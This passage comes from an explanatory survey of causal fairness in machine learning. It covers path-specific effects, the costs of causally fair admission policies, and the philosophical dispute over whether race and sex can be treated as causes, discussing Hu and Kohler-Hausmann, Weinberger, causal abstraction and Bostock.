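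*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) extended this approach into a general framework for detecting bias and making fair predictions and decisions. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) applied the same three-way split to an income gap of 10.4%, attributing about 1.5% to direct effects, 3.2% to indirect effects and 6% to spurious effects.

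### When data cannot separate the paths

All these calculations require assumptions beyond the correct arrows in the graph. If an unrecorded variable affects both a mediator and the outcome, as qualifications may have done at Berkeley, the recorded data may not be enough to determine the direct effect. Even without such a variable, the calculations assume that the mediator's value under one setting of A is independent of the outcome's value under another, given the recorded background factors. No experiment can test this assumption directly.

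Nabi and Shpitser suggest three options when the data cannot determine the unfair effect. The first is to measure the missing variable or a good proxy for it. The second is to constrain a larger effect that the data can determine and that includes the unfair paths. This works only if the effects along all the included paths have the same sign, since otherwise they could cancel. The third is to calculate a range for the unfair effect, which *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also does. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes computable, because the result would be fair only in a model that nobody believes.

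*Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that the more specific the effect one wants to estimate, the more likely it is that observational data will not be enough. Fairness to one person therefore tends to be harder to establish than fairness to a group.

### Choosing the fair paths

None of these methods can determine which paths are fair. Kilbertus and colleagues define a resolving variable as one whose dependence on A "we accept as non-discriminatory", and Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a domain-specific issue. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) has the user list the paths that business necessity justifies and requires the effects along all other paths to be zero.

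Someone who thinks applicants choose their department freely will treat the effect of gender through department choice as fair, while someone who shares Bickel and his co-authors' reservations can judge it unfair using the same graph and data. In a preprint of Chiappa's paper, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) wrote that this effect "is not unfair". The published version adds "as far as the college is concerned", which leaves open whether it is unfair in some wider sense.

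The COMPAS analysis has the same difficulty. Nabi and Shpitser treated the path through prior convictions as fair only for illustration, and a model that passes their test could still penalise people for convictions that result from heavier policing.

### The cost of causally fair policies

Even if everyone agrees on which causal paths are fair, the resulting decisions may be bad. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated a college that can admit half of 100,000 applicants and sees only their race and test score. A third of the applicants belong to a group with fewer educational opportunities, and on average these applicants are less prepared and have lower scores. The college wants to admit students who will graduate, and it also values admitting members of this group.

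Nilforoshan and colleagues computed the best admissions policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more people from the disadvantaged group.

They then proved more generally that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness, has a feasible alternative that every decision-maker in a certain class would prefer. The same holds for policies that satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate if admitted, and among people who would not.

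The theorem covers only this class of decision-makers, who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, but can disagree about how much diversity matters. It also assumes that applicants' values to the college vary continuously, without large clusters at the same value.

The proof relies on the fact that an efficient policy for such decision-makers has a cut-off for each group. With two groups, the limit on places and the first fairness equation determine both cut-offs, so any further fairness equations can hold only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem isn't specific to causal definitions.

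In the simulation, counterfactual fairness required the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. The applicants with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that same chance. Applying the rule in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group must have it too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

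This result requires that an applicant with any given score could have had any other score if their race had been different. It fails if race changes everyone's score by the same amount. For example, if belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers every applicant's score by exactly 50 points, a cut-off of 600 for that group and 650 for everyone else is counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unrealistic, but models that add an error term to the effect of race, like Kusner and colleagues' level 3 model of law students, assume them.

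A defender of causal fairness can also object that the theorem covers only decision-makers who care about who gets in and who graduates, and who give no weight to whether race influenced the decision. It leaves out anyone who thinks race should have no influence, even if that means fewer graduates and less diversity. The theorem shows that following this principle leads to such losses, but not that the principle is wrong. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather include the preference for diversity in the college's objective and choose the policy with the best expected results. This still requires causal estimates, but of how admission affects applicants instead of how race does.

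## The dispute over race and sex as causes, 2019 to 2025

All the methods described so far use arrows from race or sex to other facts about a person. Statisticians and philosophers were arguing about whether such arrows make sense long before anyone used them to train predictors. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland defended the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which he had coined with Donald Rubin. On this view, a variable is a cause only if one can say what an experimenter would do to change it. Race would not count, because nobody can assign it to a patient the way a doctor can assign a drug. The philosopher Clark Glymour disagreed in a comment published the same year, and in 2014 he and M. R. Glymour wrote a commentary called *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, list Clark Glymour with Judea Pearl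 among those who think that a variable can be a cause even when practical limits prevent experiments on it.

The main problem with manipulating race is probably conceptual rather than practical. Weinberger points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) that no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, yet it is clear what that experiment would look like. With race it is much less clear, because so much else about a person might have to change too. If changing someone's race meant changing everything else about them, it would arguably make no sense to ask whether race caused an outcome or was merely correlated with it. Kohler-Hausmann had already complained in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that the debate over manipulation "has proceeded on the wrong terms".

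Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower ones, such as changing the name on a job application to change the race an employer perceives. Madras and colleagues also accept that an attribute nobody can change may have effects. They cite Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who treat race as a bundle of parts, some of which an experimenter could in theory change. Silva later called the opposing argument a "zombie". That argument holds that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause, because race has many aspects and no single intervention obviously controls them all.

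Silva is right that this conclusion doesn't follow. But the shorthand covers interventions with different effects. In the law school model, for example, race affects college grades, but changing the name on an application would not change them. Anyone who uses a single variable called "race" still has to say which intervention it stands for.

### Racial categories as political products

At FAT* in 2019, Benthall and Haynes asked in *Racial categories in machine learning* where the values of the protected attribute come from. In the COMPAS dispute, they came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, and researchers paid little attention to how the office had classified people. Benthall and Haynes argue that race is a political category that institutions assign to people and that ranks them. In 1922, for example, the US Supreme Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan,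 because he was not Caucasian. A year later it denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind because he was not white, although he was Caucasian by the classification of the time.

This also makes the causal graph harder to draw. Benthall and Haynes cite research in which people's recorded race changed after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare, although other researchers attribute this to measurement error. If the finding is correct, race affects imprisonment and imprisonment affects recorded race. A graph without loops would then need separate variables for race at different times, but most of the models described earlier treat race as a fixed starting point.

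Benthall and Haynes see a dilemma for designers. A system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, but one that uses racial labels reinforces the categories behind that inequality. They propose learning "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation:

1. Describe each person by features related to appearance, class and ancestry.
2. Add up these features for each neighbourhood and normalise the totals.
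3. Find the combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods, using a standard technique called principal component analysis.
4. Score each person on this combination and divide people into groups at a threshold.

A fairness method can then use these groups in place of official racial categories. Benthall and Haynes did not build or test the system, and they acknowledge that the groups might not match recognizable racial ones. For instance, the strongest pattern might mostly reflect income.

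Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, agree with the diagnosis but reject replacing race with inferred groups. They argue that this evades the problem, because race has power in society even though society created it. Groups based on housing may also be of little use for studying courts, schools or employers, and people would probably interpret them as races anyway, as customers of genetic ancestry tests already do with their results.

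They propose instead to measure several dimensions of race and choose the one that suits the question. For example, the race that others see in a person may matter most for discrimination, while the race a person identifies with may matter more for voting. They also recommend studying the effects of racism instead of race, because naming race as the cause of a disparity can lead to ineffective policies. This advice is useful for measurement, but a researcher who measures perceived race still has to decide what to hold fixed when it changes.

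### Finding Jamal's counterpart

Lily Hu took up that problem in two essays for the online publication Phenomenal World in October 2019. *Disparate Causes, pt. I* discusses an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names, such as Greg and Emily, drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, such as Jamal and Lakisha. Better résumés also raised the callback rate more for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones.

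On the usual reading, the experiment measures the direct effect of race because only the name differs. Hu thinks this reading reduces race to a surface trait and discrimination to irrationality. An employer who preferred Katies to Claires would be irrational in the same way, but researchers don't run that experiment. They compare Greg with Jamal because of what those names mean in a society with a history of racial hierarchy.

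In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* she turns to path-specific methods, which try to take that history into account. Suppose Jamal is a junior with a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona High School, which is mostly Black. His white counterpart could be any of these:

- a student at the same school with the same 3.7
- a student at the same school with 3.9, after adjustment for the racial gap in grades there
- a student at a mostly white school nearby with 3.82, after adjustment for the national gap

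Each gap is equally real, so the causal facts alone don't settle which counterpart to use when judging whether an employer treated Jamal fairly. Hu concludes that moral judgements about outcomes shape the causal diagram, and not the reverse. If the diagram gives a result we reject, we will relabel its paths until it gives one we accept, so she wonders what the causal reasoning adds.

The example is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to determine the right correction from the data. The conclusion about causal reasoning is less convincing. People revise most moral principles when the results are unacceptable to them, but they can still use those principles to decide cases where they had no firm opinion beforehand.

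### Modularity and constitutive relations

At FAT* in 2020, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raised a more basic objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on the counterpart. It concerns *modularity*, the assumption that one causal mechanism can be changed without changing the others. To isolate the direct effect in the Berkeley graph, an analyst changes sex in the equation for admission and leaves department choice unchanged. This makes sense only if the mechanisms behind department choice and admission are separate, and if "sex" still means the same thing without its link to department choice.

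Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that it would. They distinguish causes from *constitutive relations*, in which one thing partly makes another what it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom don't cause a water molecule in this way, because the molecule consists of them. Removing a hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, which isn't a water molecule and has different properties.

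They illustrate the social version with Catholicism. One could draw arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility, or in the reverse direction. Both graphs seem wrong, since these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. Suppose an analyst sets "Sunday Mass" to "Saturday Shabbat service" for all Catholics. By modularity, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects, which is hard to believe.

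Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works in much the same way. In their view, part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman is that people expect men to be suited to mathematics and that more men apply to study it. The Berkeley graph shows these facts as effects of sex, but they think these facts help make sex the social status it is. Changing the facts would therefore change the category whose effect the analyst wants to measure.

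They support this with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly. We would not normally call this discrimination in the sense that applies to sex, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as a distinct type, rejecting them would be a different kind of wrong. So the supposed indirect effects of sex give its direct effect moral importance, and an analysis that removes them also removes the reason to care about the direct effect.

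Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose adding *constitutive diagrams* to causal ones, to show which practices, beliefs and social relations make up a category such as sex. People could then debate which ways of acting on the category are wrong, and ask how its meaning would change if some of its parts changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not draw such a diagram for sex, and they leave open how to decide what belongs in one.

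Changing a category is also different from changing one person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a particular Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but reply that data about individuals matter here only as evidence about the categories in general. Their reply is fair for a graph meant to describe a whole society, but weaker against a small experiment, which leaves the social meaning of its categories more or less unchanged.

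Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend the criticism to counterfactuals in general. They ask which theory of race could support the question "what if Nora had not been Latina?" Sceptics deny that races exist, so for them there is nothing to change. Social constructionists hold that history and power created races, and Kasirzadeh and Smart think this too arguably rules out changing race on its own. They consider the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, scientifically outdated. They also reject Kusner and colleagues' appeal to perceived race because people have no agreed conception of race to perceive.

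Kasirzadeh and Smart also point out that philosophers often evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours, and that similarity is vague. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world with a holocaust is very unlike ours. When a counterfactual concerns a social category such as race, somebody has to choose which similarities count. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore list ten kinds of assumption that designers should state, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what harm their choice might do.

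Counterfactual fairness changes a person's race and recalculates whatever the model makes depend on race. Part of their case rests on the mistaken claim that it keeps everything else the same. They make a better point when they ask how anyone knows what does not depend on race.

### Signals of race

Weinberger's reply starts from the résumé experiment, which he considers a fairly clear test of one type of discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the name on a résumé, which employers treat as a signal of the applicant's race, rather than changing anyone's race. Weinberger calls this *signal manipulation*. In a graph where race affects callbacks both through qualifications and through the employer's identification of the applicant's race, the experiment tests only the second path. It does not require imagining Jamal living his whole life as a white man, which would be the wrong comparison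 anyway because that man might never have applied for the job.

James Greiner and Donald Rubin instead propose replacing race in the graph with the employer's perception of race. Weinberger objects that the employer's perception cannot explain the applicant's qualifications, which earlier discrimination by other people may have affected. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann returned to the perception-based approach in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024).

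Weinberger accepts that deciding whether a name, an accent or an address counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question. But he denies that race must be only the sum of its signals just because it is socially constructed. If a name is a signal of race and not a part of it, an experimenter can change one without changing the other, and modularity still holds.

### Race at two levels

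In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to answer the modularity objection without denying that names, schools and social position may partly constitute race. Their solution uses two models at different levels of detail. They think both sides wrongly assume that everything has to go into one graph.

Their introductory example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. A detailed model represents whether the bird sees crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise, while a simpler model represents only whether it sees red or blue. An *alignment* links the two by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. One cannot change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, so a single graph containing both colour and shade would violate modularity. With two models, modularity has to hold only within each model.

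The simpler model is acceptable if the alignment is *causally consistent*, meaning that changing the shade and then translating the result into the simpler model gives the same answer as translating the change first and then making it in the simpler model. The bird example meets this condition because the bird pecks at every shade of red and no shade of blue.

For race, the detailed model contains a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education, social relations and so on, and the alignment maps these to a race. A second alignment maps people to résumés. Any résumé could belong to many different people, and Mossé and colleagues match it to the race most common among them. If both alignments are consistent, then

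P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

and the experiment measures an effect of race itself. Changing the name is one way of changing race, just as changing crimson to cyan is one way of changing red to blue.

This account depends heavily on the consistency condition, which fails when different ways of changing race have different effects. In an invented example, employers call back 9% of applicants with a certain résumé. Changing the name from Greg to Jamal lowers this to 6%, while changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it to 8%. Each change alters the race an employer would most likely infer, but one effect is three points and the other is one, so "the effect of race" is not a single number. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, with some way of combining the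 different effects. They say that how to combine the effects and how much variation to tolerate are partly moral questions. Whether any plausible alignment for race is consistent across many settings is an open empirical question.

They object that Weinberger avoids the problem by narrowing what counts as race. To protect modularity everywhere, he would have to treat names, universities, economic status and even relations of subordination as signals of race. Only appearance and ancestry would then constitute race, which amounts to rejecting the fuller social view that prompted the dispute. This narrow view also does not easily account for people whose racial classification differs from what their ancestry would suggest, such as those who pass as members of another race. They also cite evidence collected by Hu that a racially marked name changes how people interpret other details, such as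 an applicant's university or home town.

Weinberger's account still seems sufficient for the résumé experiment alone. If the name Jamal makes an employer think less of the same degree, that is one way the name lowers the callback rate, and random assignment captures it. The objection is stronger against the large graphs that fairness researchers use, where race, neighbourhood and schooling are separate variables and the analyst changes them one at a time.

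Mossé and colleagues' solution also creates a problem for those graphs. If neighbourhood partly constitutes race, it belongs in the detailed model and can no longer be a mediator between race and a decision in the simpler one. Anyone using a path-specific method would therefore have to settle whether neighbourhood is an effect of race or a part of it before labelling the path through neighbourhood fair or unfair.

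### Bostock and the choice of comparison

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an employer who fires a man for being gay discriminates because of sex. The majority used a counterfactual test that, in its words, "directs us to change one thing at a time". The trouble is that there are two ways to change the employee's sex:

| Imagined employee | What stays the same | Fired? |
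|---|---|---|
| A woman attracted to men | Attraction to men | No |
| A woman attracted to women | Sexual orientation | Yes |

The majority made the first comparison and found sex discrimination, while the dissenters made the second and found none. More evidence about the employer could not settle the disagreement, because both sides agreed on what he would have done in each case. It is also impossible to change only the employee's sex. Sexual orientation is a relation between a person's own sex and the sex of the people they are attracted to, so if the employee's sex changes, either his orientation or his attraction to men must change too.

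Mossé and colleagues' framework can represent both readings, which makes the disagreement explicit but does not resolve it. In the first, sexual orientation is not part of gender. In the second, gender has four values, because men and women are each divided by whether they conform to gender norms, and having a same-sex partner counts as not conforming. Firing a man for being gay is then an effect of gender.

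Deciding what constitutes gender isn't always enough to settle what an experiment should vary, either. Suppose researchers send a male and a female actor to job interviews, both wearing skirts. This design is correct if the researchers want to know whether employers treat men who break clothing norms as well as women who follow them, even though those norms may well be part of gender, which seems to be a reason to vary the clothes too. Mossé and colleagues conclude that the choice of what to vary depends on which groups deserve similar treatment.

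On this point they agree with the critics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that even a complete account of what sex is would have to be combined with a moral theory of which treatment is wrong. Hu's high school example and Kasirzadeh and Smart's list of assumptions lead to the same conclusion, and Weinberger says something similar about signals.

They still disagree about whether discrimination is a causal matter once someone has made that judgement. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that discriminating by sex means acting on the social meanings that constitute sex, so separating direct from indirect effects has little moral basis. Mossé and colleagues reply that this is a second kind of causal claim. If parents forbid a child to watch *Game of Thrones*, one can ask whether they would have allowed it if she were an adult, which changes her category, or if society had different norms about childhood,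 which changes what the category consists of. They think either kind of claim could define discrimination, a causal model can express both, and the choice between them depends partly on what makes discrimination wrong.
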